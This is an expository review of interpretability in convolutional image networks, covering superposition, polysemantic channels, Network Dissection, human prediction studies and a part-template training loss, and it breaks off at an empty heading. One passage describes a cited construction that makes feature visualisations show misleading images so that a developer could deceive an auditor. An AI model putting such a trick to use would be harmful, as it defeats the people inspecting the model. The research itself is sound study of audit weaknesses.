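# Disentangled and inherently interpretable convolutional representations: methods and their limits

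## Filters, feature maps and why they are hard to read

A convolutional neural network takes an image and calculates an output, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Each layer of the network applies a set of small filters to the output of the previous layer. Training adjusts the numbers in these filters, using many example images, until the network's outputs are right often enough. The trained network contains millions of unlabeled numbers, so a person who wants to know why it classified a photograph as a dog has to work out what the filters respond to.

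### Convolution, step by step

A filter is a small grid of weights. For example, a two-by-two filter might have −1 in both left-hand cells and +1 in both right-hand cells. We can apply it to a four-by-four-pixel image in which every row reads 0, 0, 1, 1 (dark on the left, bright on the right). Starting with the filter over the top left corner, we multiply each weight by the pixel under it and add the four products. All four pixels there are dark, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, the filter covers two dark pixels on its left and two bright ones on its right, so the sum is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. After one more step, all four pixels are bright, and the sum is −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. The lower positions give the same sums, so the result is a three-by-three grid in which every row reads 0, 2, 0.

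This sliding calculation is called convolution, and the grid it produces is the filter's feature map. Here the map marks vertical edges that are brighter on the right.

The layer then adds a constant, called the bias, to every value and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. If the bright half of the image were on the left, the same filter would give −2 at the border, and ReLU would turn that into 0. A bias of −1 would lower the original edge's value to 1, and any edge whose sum is below 1 would become 0 after ReLU.

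A layer usually has dozens or hundreds of filters, each with its own feature map. These maps are stacked, and each one is a channel, also called a "unit" or "neuron" in much of the literature. A filter in the next layer covers the same small window in every channel, with separate weights for each, so it can combine an edge from one channel with a patch of texture from another.

The receptive field of a value in a feature map is the region of the image that can influence that value. For the edge filter, it is two by two pixels. A two-by-two filter in the next layer covers four neighbouring values of the edge map, which together depend on three by three pixels, and the receptive field keeps growing with depth. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) reviews work reporting that the part of the receptive field that matters in practice is smaller than this arithmetic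 implies.

### What the filters respond to

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, channel by channel. Early layers detected edges and curves, and later layers detected features such as floppy ears and wheels. In some cases the weights themselves could be interpreted. One curve detector takes input from a cruder curve detector in an earlier layer through a five-by-five grid of weights. The positive weights lie along a curve, so the later detector adds up short curve segments where they would fall on a longer curve. To check their account of how such a detector worked, the researchers used it to set all the weights by hand, and the handmade version behaved much like the learned one.

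Other channels are harder to interpret. One in a late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues ruled out a hidden common theme by generating images that activate the channel as strongly as possible. These images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing common to all three. A filter that responds to unrelated things in this way is called polysemantic. The term does not apply to a filter that responds to different views of the same thing, such as a channel in the same network that detects dog heads whether they face left or right.

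One channel in the network ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) measured how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to its activation. The contributions for clock images and for cauliflower images had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean the same channels contributed in the same proportions, so the two kinds of image activate the channel largely through different channels in the previous layer.

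Mixed channels also make the weights between them hard to interpret. If a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which no one can examine separately. Researchers disagree about how much of a network has this problem. After what they describe as thousands of hours of study, Olah and colleagues hold that most channels, or failing that some other directions in a layer, are understandable. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts a 2013 study of vision networks by Szegedy and others, which found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of them.

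### Features that lie between the channels

A filter can look mixed simply because the layer's features lie along directions other than the channel axes. Suppose a layer has two channels and represents two features, wheels and fur. Before ReLU, a wheel in the image adds (1, 1) to the pair of channel values, and fur adds (1, −1). Channel 1 rises by 1 for either feature, so the images that activate it include both bicycles and cats.

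The layer as a whole still distinguishes the two features. Half the sum of the channel values is the amount of wheel, and half the difference is the amount of fur. For example, an image with 3 units of wheel and 1 of fur gives channel values of (4, 2), so half the sum is 3 and half the difference is 1.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees fixes this, because each new axis, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1), then carries one feature. The weights of the next layer can form the same combinations, so the network loses nothing by storing features along these diagonal directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the general point that as long as the feature directions are perpendicular, every channel can take part in every feature and a later linear step can still recover each feature without interference from the others.

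ReLU, however, acts on each channel separately, so it would cut fur's (1, −1) to (1, 0). One wheel plus one unit of fur gives (2, 0), and two units of fur give (2, −2), which ReLU also cuts to (2, 0), so the next layer could no longer tell these images apart. Training with ReLU therefore tends to favour features that line up with channels. This is only a tendency, as Elhage and colleagues stress, and many channels stay mixed.

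### Superposition

Rotating the axes cannot give each feature its own channel when a layer stores more features than it has channels, which is called superposition. For example, two channels might store wheel at (1, 0), fur at (−0.5, 0.87) and leaves at (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart, but the axes stay 90 degrees apart however they are rotated. At most one feature can therefore lie on an axis, and the value along that axis still includes minus half of each of the other two.

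Such a layer is still usable. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the channel values by that feature's direction, adds the products, and applies ReLU:

| Present in the image | Channel values | Wheel, fur and leaves as read |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Wheel and fur | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Wheel, fur and leaves | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature on its own is recovered exactly, because ReLU removes the false readings of −0.5 for the other two. Two features together are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features seldom occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats rare features as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

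Elhage and colleagues give a formal test for superposition. If the columns of a matrix W are the feature directions, then WᵀW contains the dot products between them, and superposition is present when WᵀW has no inverse. For the wheel and fur of the previous example, WᵀW has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so it has an inverse. For the three features at 120 degrees, it has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, so every row adds up to zero and no inverse exists.

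They also showed that ordinary training produces such arrangements. Their small network had to squeeze a list of invented features x through a narrower layer and rebuild it as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is the bias. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, and errors on important features counted for more. With five features and two channels, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest when all of them were always present. When each was absent 80% of the time it stored four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU it never stored more features than it had channels. The error of that linear version behaves roughly like

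Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ its direction. The first sum falls as more features get a direction of full length, the second rises as directions overlap, and beyond one feature per channel the overlap always costs at least as much as the extra feature gains. ReLU changes the balance because it makes negative overlaps free whenever a single feature is present.

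In that experiment the narrow layer had no ReLU, unlike the layers of a real convolutional network. A further experiment added a ReLU to that layer and trained its 40 channels to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each channel responded to only one feature when the features were always present. A few channels mixed features slightly when each feature appeared one time in ten, and all of them did so heavily when each feature appeared one time in a thousand.

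All of this concerns invented features, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In InceptionV1, a real network, Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one of the later layers, with weights for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature was spread over several channels that mainly detect dogs. This is good evidence that training mixes features that were separate a layer earlier, but it does not prove superposition in the strict sense, because nobody has counted the features in that layer and shown that they outnumber the channels.

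The toy model also implies that later layers should be more mixed, because they detect rarer things than edges, and Elhage and colleagues report that this is true of InceptionV1. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) reports the same trend between the last two stages of ResNet-50, but the result adds little because part of the score cannot separate real groups from chance. That part compares how well the image patches that activate a channel most strongly fall into groups with how well randomly rotated copies of the same data do, but a rotation leaves every distance between points unchanged.

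Superposition is one of several causes of mixed filters. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes superposition from mixed filters for this reason, and Gupta and Kumar cite work in which mixed neurons arose from noise during training rather than from a lack of capacity. Knowing that a channel responds to both clocks and cauliflower is not enough to identify the cause, but the remedy depends on it. Misaligned features require only a change of axes, while superposed features require either a different training procedure or a description with more entries than the layer has channels. Sparse autoencoders are trained to learn such a description.

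### Readable by design or explained afterwards

In a disentangled representation, each unit or direction carries one meaning, and each meaning has its own unit or direction. Twenty filters that all detect wheels would meet the first condition but not the second. The term comes from work on representation learning by Bengio and others, who wanted networks to separate the "factors of variation" in their data. For years, researchers mostly applied it to image generators with a few broad factors, such as lighting or rotation. Zhang and Zhu apply it to the middle layers of convolutional classifiers, aiming for one object part per filter.

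An inherently interpretable network is one whose structure or training makes its calculation serve as the explanation. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, express the general approach as minimising the average prediction error plus C times a penalty for being hard to interpret, subject to any hard constraints on the model's form. The constant C sets how much accuracy the designer will trade for interpretability. They also distinguish fully interpretable models from partly interpretable ones. A convolutional network with one interpretable layer is only partly interpretable, since the layers before and after it may still be opaque.

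Post-hoc explanation starts with a network already trained without regard to readability. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations cannot be fully faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be identical to it. Her example is a system that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race. An explanation based on race could approximate the predictions well, even though the system never uses race.

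The argument is sound for explanations that imitate a network, but it does not apply to methods that take the network itself apart. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits each mixed channel of a trained network into parts that add up exactly to the original value, so the calculation is unchanged. It is still an open question whether the name a person gives to each part is correct.

Correctly naming what a feature detects does not explain how the network uses it. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Zhang and Zhu describe a network trained to detect lipstick whose score hardly changed when researchers masked the mouth or pasted in another one, because the network was relying on other parts of the face. Even a filter that responded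 only to mouths would not have explained that network's lipstick score. To find out what a feature does, one has to trace its weights through the later layers or change its value and see how the output changes.

### Networks that choose actions

A visual policy network takes an image, such as a video game frame, and outputs a probability for each available action. In a maze with four moves, it might give 0.7 to "left" and 0.1 to each of the others, and the program samples its next move from these probabilities. The early layers are convolutional, as in a classifier. Many of these networks have a second output, the value function, which estimates future reward from the current situation, usually giving distant rewards less weight. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, without labels for the right move in each image. The program plays and collects reward, and training raises the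 probability of actions that brought more reward than the value function predicted and lowers it for those that brought less. For example, if the value function predicted 5 and the program then collected 7, the moves that led to that reward become more likely.

Reinforcement learning trains on rewards instead of class labels, so nothing ties a filter to an object that people have a word for. Each action also changes the next image, so a full explanation has to cover a course of play as well as a single frame. Rudin and colleagues list interpretable reinforcement learning among their ten open challenges, along with supervised and unsupervised disentanglement.

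They also argue that interpretable models are not generally less accurate, even in computer vision. Elhage and colleagues, however, expect that removing superposition from a network of fixed size would greatly reduce its performance. How far can training or later analysis make the features of a convolutional network readable, and how much would this reduce performance? If every feature in a policy network were readable, would that explain the whole policy, from the pixels to the chosen action?

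## How the interpretability of a filter is measured

Researchers measure a filter's interpretability in two main ways. They compare where the filter responds with regions that people have labelled, or they show people images that activate the filter and test whether those people can predict its response to new images.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the comparison with labels. They merged several datasets into one, which they named Broden, with labels for almost 1,200 concepts: objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. The method scores a filter in four steps:

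1. Run every image through the network, collect all the values in the filter's feature maps, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image, filling in values between neighbouring points, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels form the filter's mask.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are in both the mask and the labelled region (the intersection) and the pixels that are in at least one of them (the union). Add up each count over all the images and divide the first total by the second.
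4. Name the filter after the concept with the highest ratio, provided the ratio is above 0.04.

Suppose a filter's mask covers 60 pixels in a photograph of a bicycle. The label "wheel" covers 100 pixels, and 40 of these are inside the mask. The intersection is 40 and the union is 60 + 100 − 40 = 120, so the ratio for this image alone is 40/120 ≈ 0.33. A second photograph has no wheel, but the mask covers 40 pixels of a round table. This adds 40 to the union and nothing to the intersection, so the ratio over both images is 40/160 = 0.25, well above the limit.

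The limit of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. But a much higher limit would rule out large concepts. If sky fills 10% of the pixels, a mask that covers 0.5% of them cannot score above 0.05, even if it contains only sky. Bau and colleagues report that other limits change how many filters pass but leave the ranking of networks stable.

The method gives each filter only its best-matching name, so it does not detect when a filter responds to a mixture of concepts. For example, a filter that responds to both clocks and cauliflower could be counted as a clock detector.

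To check the automatic channel names, the researchers showed people 15 highlighted image patches per channel of AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the last layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic names and 82% of the human ones. These figures exclude channels that people had failed to name consistently, about a quarter of those in the last layer.

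A layer's score is the number of different concepts its filters detect, so twenty wheel detectors add only one to it. The score depends partly on the layer's width. When Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 channels, they found many more concepts, although accuracy was half a percentage point lower.

### The rotation experiment

Szegedy and others found that single neurons were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. If that were true in general, the names Network Dissection gives to channels would reveal little about the channels themselves, because any other set of directions would yield about as many names.

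Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and multiplied the values of the 256 channels in its last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix, so that each new channel was a mixture of the old ones. When they ran Network Dissection again, the number of different concepts that the channels matched had fallen by 80%. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the rotation increased.

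As with the diagonal wheel and fur directions, the later layers can undo the rotation by first multiplying by Qᵀ. Two networks can therefore give identical outputs for every image even though one has five times as many readable channels as the other.

The longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that channels are significantly more interpretable than an arbitrary set of axes would be. This fits Elhage and colleagues' argument that ReLU favours features aligned with channels. However, the experiment compares the channels only with random directions. There may be better axes, like the 45-degree ones that separated wheels from fur, but a random rotation of 256 channels is very unlikely to find them.

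### Measures for object parts

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, needed a stricter test because they were training each filter to respond to a single object part. Their first measure, part interpretability, uses the same 0.5% threshold but calculates the overlap separately for each image. A filter matches a part in an image if the overlap is above 0.2. Two regions of equal size reach 0.2 when they share a third of their area. The filter's score is the share of images in which it matches its best part. For example, a filter that matches the head in 60 of 100 bird photographs and the torso in 50 scores 0.6.

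A filter that matched the head in the same 60 photographs and never matched the torso would also score 0.6, so this measure does not penalise mixtures either. It also uses images of only one category per filter, so a bird-head filter's score would not fall if the filter also responded to car wheels. The parts are broad, as "head" includes the beak and eyes, and "torso" includes the neck and wings. Even so, filters in an ordinary AlexNet averaged only 0.35 on six kinds of animal, well below those in the interpretable CNN.

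The second measure, location instability, starts from the point where a filter responds most strongly. If the filter always detects the same part, this peak should stay at a similar distance from a landmark such as the animal's head. Zhang and colleagues divide the distance by the diagonal of the image and take the standard deviation over the 100 images with the strongest responses:

D = √Var(distance from peak to landmark / image diagonal)

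If the image diagonal is 300 pixels and the distances in three images are 30, 60 and 90 pixels, the scaled distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and D is about 0.08. If all three distances were 60 pixels, D would be zero. The final score is the average of D over all landmarks and filters, and lower is better. Ordinary networks score around 0.14, and the interpretable CNN scores lower.

Pose affects this measure. A filter that found a cat's front paws in every image would still have some instability relative to the head, because cats move their paws. The measure also uses only the filter's peak response, so a filter that responds most strongly to heads and almost as strongly to legs can score as well as one that responds only to heads.

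Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that these measures suit only parts in "ball-like areas" of objects with a strong fixed structure. A single point summarizes a head's position fairly well, but the strongest response to a stretch of sky may fall anywhere within it. A filter that responded to sky in every image would therefore look unstable. It would also fail the part test, which has no label for sky. Shen and colleagues instead measure how consistent each filter's pattern is across images and how much the patterns of different filters vary.

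The objection has some merit because Zhang is also an author of the later work. Training the interpretable CNN pushes each filter towards one compact peak, so a low instability score partly confirms that the training worked as intended. The newer measures have a similar weakness, since Shen and colleagues designed them alongside a network trained for consistent and varied patterns.

### Asking people to predict the response

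In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested people's understanding without any list of concepts. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

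The example images were either photographs or synthetic images called feature visualisations. To make a feature visualisation, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the channel's activation. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to half the time with no examples. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. Experts did no better than laypeople, and channels chosen for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

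Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used this task to test whether larger networks are easier to understand. This was plausible because a network with more channels has less need for superposition. They compared nine networks with 6.8 to 89 million weights, trained on datasets of about one million to 400 million images. They tested 84 randomly chosen channels per network, with 30 people for each channel. Of the more than 130,000 responses they collected, 76,000 passed their quality checks.

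With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), and the most recent designs did slightly worse. Network Dissection had ranked ResNet above GoogLeNet. Both results can be right, because Network Dissection counts the concepts a layer detects, while the human test measures how predictable an average channel is.

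The choice task also has a flaw that affects comparisons between networks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each channel's range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. People should have had to guess, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They could still see the weakly activating examples, so they could choose by elimination.

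Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. ResNet-50's score is only 23 points above its baseline, and the transformer's is further above its own, so subtracting the baselines reverses their ranking. The original scores still show that people learn something from the examples, but differences of a few points between networks are not reliable.

### Whether synthetic images can be trusted

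Synthetic images are less helpful than photographs, but a more basic problem is that they can be unrelated to how a channel responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks with this property in *Don't trust your eyes*.

One of their constructions combines a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and a small classifier E that gives 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. With a very large constant k, the new unit can be written as

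A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but anyone who visualises it sees a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A developer with something to hide could mislead an auditor who relied on synthetic images.

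Ordinary networks contain no such trick, so the researchers also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They generated an image for each class, such as "cat", and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by real photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for the synthetic cat were about as different from those for real cats as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. A synthetic image can therefore activate the "cat" output strongly without activating the same intermediate features as real cats. The test covered one network and one way of generating images.

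Geirhos and colleagues proved that the images that activate a neural network's unit most and least, together with the two activation values, do not determine how the unit responds to any other input. For any unit, there is another with the same two extremes whose other responses differ so much that no prediction method is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint. The proof rules out only a guarantee, and the 82% in Borowski's experiment shows that synthetic images often help in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

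This weakens Olah and colleagues' argument, based partly on synthetic images, that the cat-and-car channel in InceptionV1 has no hidden common theme. It does not affect the evidence from their handmade curve detector.

### Automated scores and newer human tests

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 channels in GoogLeNet with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a computed measure of how similar two images look. According to Colin and colleagues, the automated score correlates with the human results, and differences in this score between networks come mainly from a minority of very unclear channels.

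*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) adds separate scores for how clear a component's example images are, how many meanings they suggest, and how far components duplicate one another. In its user studies, the computed scores often outperformed the participants. The scores are therefore useful for finding patterns, but a pattern that only a program can find is hardly readable. The paper also reports that smaller, less accurate convolutional networks tend to be less interpretable, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from size or accuracy.

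Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with two tasks that people cannot solve by elimination. In one, people saw examples of a feature and clicked on the place in a new image where they expected it to respond. In the other, they described the feature in their own words, and a program compared the description with the example images and with other people's descriptions. The study collected 13,400 responses from 377 people on features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from six vision transformers.

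The networks' median scores for clicking ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. An ordinary classifier trained on labelled images scored highest, ahead of four more general networks of similar size. Interpretability did not correlate significantly with accuracy, but six networks are too few to rule out a substantial relationship. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of the general networks, although it had the lowest score for clicking.

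Networks whose features responded in small areas did better on both tasks. Compact features are easier to click on, as in the objection about ball-shaped parts, but this cannot be the whole explanation because the descriptions showed the same pattern. However, Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between how concentrated a channel's response was and how well people could predict it.

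### Weak responses, missing labels and effects on the output

Nearly all of these scores are computed from a filter's strongest responses, but later layers also receive its weaker ones. Suppose a channel has the value 10 at 0.5% of positions, 1 at another 40%, and zero elsewhere. The strong responses contribute 0.05 to its average value and the weak ones contribute 0.4, so the threshold in Network Dissection would discard most of what the channel passes to later layers.

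Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people understand a channel's weaker responses. They repeated the choice task on two networks with the same example images, but drew the strongly activating test image from around the 99th percentile instead of the very top, and the weakly activating one from a correspondingly less extreme point. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. It fell further at the 95th percentile. A score of 80% on the easiest version is therefore weak evidence that people understand a channel's typical behaviour.

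Network Dissection is also limited by its labels. It gives a low score to a filter that detects something recognisable but absent from Broden, which helps to explain why first-layer filters score poorly, since few of the available labels fit them. Prediction tasks need no labels, but people can succeed at them without knowing what a filter detects. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and could not tell why.

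None of the scores measures what a filter does to the network's output. The rotation experiment shows this clearly because it removed most of the named channels without changing a single prediction. Borowski and colleagues cite work by Morcos and others suggesting that easily understood units matter less to a network than the rest. Colin and colleagues come closer by testing only features that contributed strongly to a classifier's predictions, three for each of 559 images. But their participants only had to say where a feature responds or what it looks like, not how the classifier uses it.

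## Training each filter to respond to one object part

A designer can add a term to the training loss that is low only when a filter responds to one thing, rather than search a trained network for readable filters. The interpretable CNN of Zhang and colleagues uses this approach. Its training images have only category labels, such as "bird", with no marks showing where the heads or legs are. The method assumes that a part such as a head appears at one place in a photograph of one animal, while a texture such as fur appears at many. A filter whose feature map has a single peak is therefore more likely to be detecting a part.

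### Templates and the mask

Suppose a filter's feature map has n by n positions. For each position μ there is a fixed template, a grid of the same size that describes the ideal map for a part located at μ. Its values are

tᵢⱼ = τ · max(1 − βd/n, −1)

where d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from μ to the cell (i, j). Zhang and colleagues set β to 4 and τ to 0.5/n². One further template, the negative template, has the value −τ in every cell and stands for images that do not contain the part. This makes n² + 1 templates in total.

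On a three-by-three map, τ is 0.5/9, or about 0.056. The template for the centre has τ in the middle, −τ/3 in the four cells beside it and −τ in the corners. To score a map against a template, we multiply the two grids cell by cell and add the products. A map with 6 at the centre, 3 in one corner and zero elsewhere scores 6τ − 3τ ≈ 0.167 against the centre template. Without the corner peak, it would score 6τ ≈ 0.333. The two-peaked map scores −0.167 against the template for that corner and −0.5 against the negative template, so the centre template fits best. If the templates had zeros in place of their negative values, the corner peak would not lower the score against the centre template.

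The network also uses the templates as masks whenever it processes an image. It finds the strongest value in the feature map, multiplies the map cell by cell by the template for that position, and replaces negative results with zero. In the example, the centre becomes 6τ ≈ 0.333 and the corner becomes −3τ, which the last step turns into zero. The next layer therefore receives only the central peak. On a larger map of 14 by 14 positions, the mask is wider and keeps the positions within three steps of the peak, at most 25 of the 196.

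The mask always comes from one of the n² position templates, even when a filter for bird heads processes a photograph of a cat, because the network is not given the category in advance. Only the loss discourages a filter from responding to the wrong category.

### The loss

The loss first turns the scores into probabilities:

p(x|T) = exp(score of x against T) / Z_T

Here x is a feature map, T is a template, and Z_T is the sum of the same exponential over the filter's maps for all training images. The templates all have the same prior probability, which is one in ten for a three-by-three map. The loss for one filter is the negative mutual information between its feature maps and the templates:

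Loss = −Σ_T p(T) Σₓ p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)]

Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature map reduces uncertainty about which template it belongs to. It is zero if every map fits all the templates equally well. With ten equally likely templates, its maximum is log 10 ≈ 2.3, reached when the template can be determined with certainty from each map.

The strength of the peak matters as well as its isolation. If we ignore differences between the Z_T, a single central peak of 6 raises the probability of the centre template from 10% to only 16%. A peak of 60 raises it to 95%, or to 88% if there is also a peak of 30 in a corner.

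Zhang and colleagues show that the loss can be split into three terms:

Loss = −H(T) + H(T′|X) + Σₓ p(T⁺, x) H(T⁺|x)

H stands for entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures uncertainty. H(T) depends only on the prior probabilities, so training cannot change it. H(T′|X) is the entropy between categories: it treats all the position templates as one label, "present", and measures how uncertain the feature map leaves us about whether the image belongs to the filter's category. H(T⁺|x) is the entropy over positions, meaning the uncertainty about where the part is if it is present. A map that makes two positions equally likely has a position entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.69, and a map that settles on one position has zero. (The published formula for this entropy lacks its minus sign, but the derivation requires one.)

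Nobody tells a filter which category to represent. The training program assigns it to the category whose images activate it most on average. If bird images produce an average total activation of 40 and cat images 10, the filter becomes a bird filter. For each bird image, the program then takes the template at the filter's peak as the target, and for every other image it takes the negative template. After the early stages of training the target usually fits far better than the other templates, so the program approximates the gradient with the target alone:

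∂Loss/∂xᵢⱼ ≈ −(p(T) tᵢⱼ / Z_T) · exp(score) · log [p(x|T) / p(x)]

When a map fits its target better than it fits the templates on average, the logarithm is positive. Training then raises the map's values where the template is positive and lowers them where the template is negative. In the three-by-three example, the 6 at the centre grows and the 3 in the corner shrinks. For an image of another category, every tᵢⱼ is −τ, so training lowers the whole map. The program adds this gradient, with a small weight, to the ordinary classification gradient.

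The loss does not compare what the filter responds to in different images. A filter that peaked on the head in half the bird photographs and on the tail in the other half could have low entropy both between categories and over positions. Such a filter is unlikely in practice, because most photographs show both parts and would produce two peaks. But the loss encourages consistency only indirectly, so experiments are needed to check whether a filter responds to the same part across images.

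### Results of the first study

Zhang and colleagues modified AlexNet and three VGG networks, all plain stacks of convolutional layers. They applied the loss and the mask to the top convolutional layer and added a second layer of the same kind above it. The lower layers started with weights from a network trained on 1.2 million photographs. They then trained most of the networks to distinguish one animal category from everything else, using 37 categories from three datasets.

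The table gives the filters' average part interpretability (higher is better) for the six animals in the Pascal VOC Part dataset, and their location instability (lower is better) for the birds in the CUB200-2011 dataset.

| Network | Part interpretability, ordinary | Part interpretability, interpretable CNN | Location instability, ordinary | Location instability, interpretable CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
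| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 0.150 | 0.070 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.148 | 0.065 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.148 | 0.073 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.137 | 0.076 |

When each filter was trained to respond to one object part, the average VGG-16 filter matched its best part in 77% of images, up from about half. The gains varied widely. In VGG-16, the score for dog filters rose from 0.534 to 0.900. In VGG-S, the score for cow filters rose only from 0.235 to 0.291, and the score for sheep filters fell from 0.287 to 0.251. The average VGG-S filter still matched a part in fewer than 40% of images after this training.

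Networks trained on all six animals at once also improved. VGG-16's score rose from 0.710 to 0.938 with one standard classification loss and from 0.723 to 0.897 with another.

These comparisons favour the interpretable CNN, because the researchers measured its feature maps after applying the mask. A masked map contains one compact region, so it cannot cover both a cat's head and its back legs in the same image. The part score could therefore rise even if the filter itself still responded to as many different parts as before. The extra layer also complicates the comparison, since the ordinary networks in the first study did not have one.

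### Separating the loss from the mask and the extra layer

*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended the first study and tested these differences separately. Adding an ordinary layer to VGG-16, with no mask or filter loss, reduced its location instability on the CUB birds from 0.137 to 0.097. The interpretable version reached 0.076, so the extra layer alone could account for about two thirds of the original improvement. For AlexNet, the share was about 40%.

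They then kept the mask but removed the filter loss. This made almost no difference to the top layer's instability, the measure that the first study had used as its main evidence. On the Pascal VOC animals, VGG-16 had an instability of 0.094 without the loss and 0.096 with it. In the other three networks, the loss improved the figure by 0.001 or 0.002.

The effect of the loss is clearer in the feature maps before masking. Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of a filter's total activation that fell inside the region the mask would keep. They called this share semantic purity, although it measures how concentrated the activation is, not what the activation means. For VGG-16 on the Pascal VOC animals, it was 0.370 without the loss and 0.566 with it. The loss also helped in the lower of the two modified layers, where instability was 0.139 in an ordinary network, 0.134 with the mask alone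 and 0.126 with both the mask and the loss.

The loss also made filters more specific to one category. In VGG-16 trained on the six animals without the loss, the average peak was 40.5 on a filter's own category and 12.9 on the others, a ratio of about three. With the loss, the averages were 948.9 and 81.5, a ratio of almost twelve. The peaks were also much larger, as expected from a loss that favours strong ones. Individual filters were also more useful in the interpretable CNN. The peak of a single VGG-16 filter distinguished birds from random images with an average accuracy of 82.4% in the interpretable CNN and 72.1% in the ordinary network.

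The purity figure also means that about 43% of the activation in VGG-16 still fell outside the mask after training with the loss. The mask removes this activation before it reaches the later layers. Unlike with an ordinary filter, a correct description of the region around the peak therefore covers everything the filter passes on. But the interpretable unit is the filter together with its mask, because the filter alone still responds elsewhere.

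Many filters also represent the same part. Zhang and colleagues labelled the filters by hand and assigned "torso" to 75% of those in the horse network and 52% of those in the sheep network. The loss treats each filter separately and has no term that discourages duplicates. With such duplicates, the layer would not be fully disentangled even if every filter represented only one part.

### What the method leaves out

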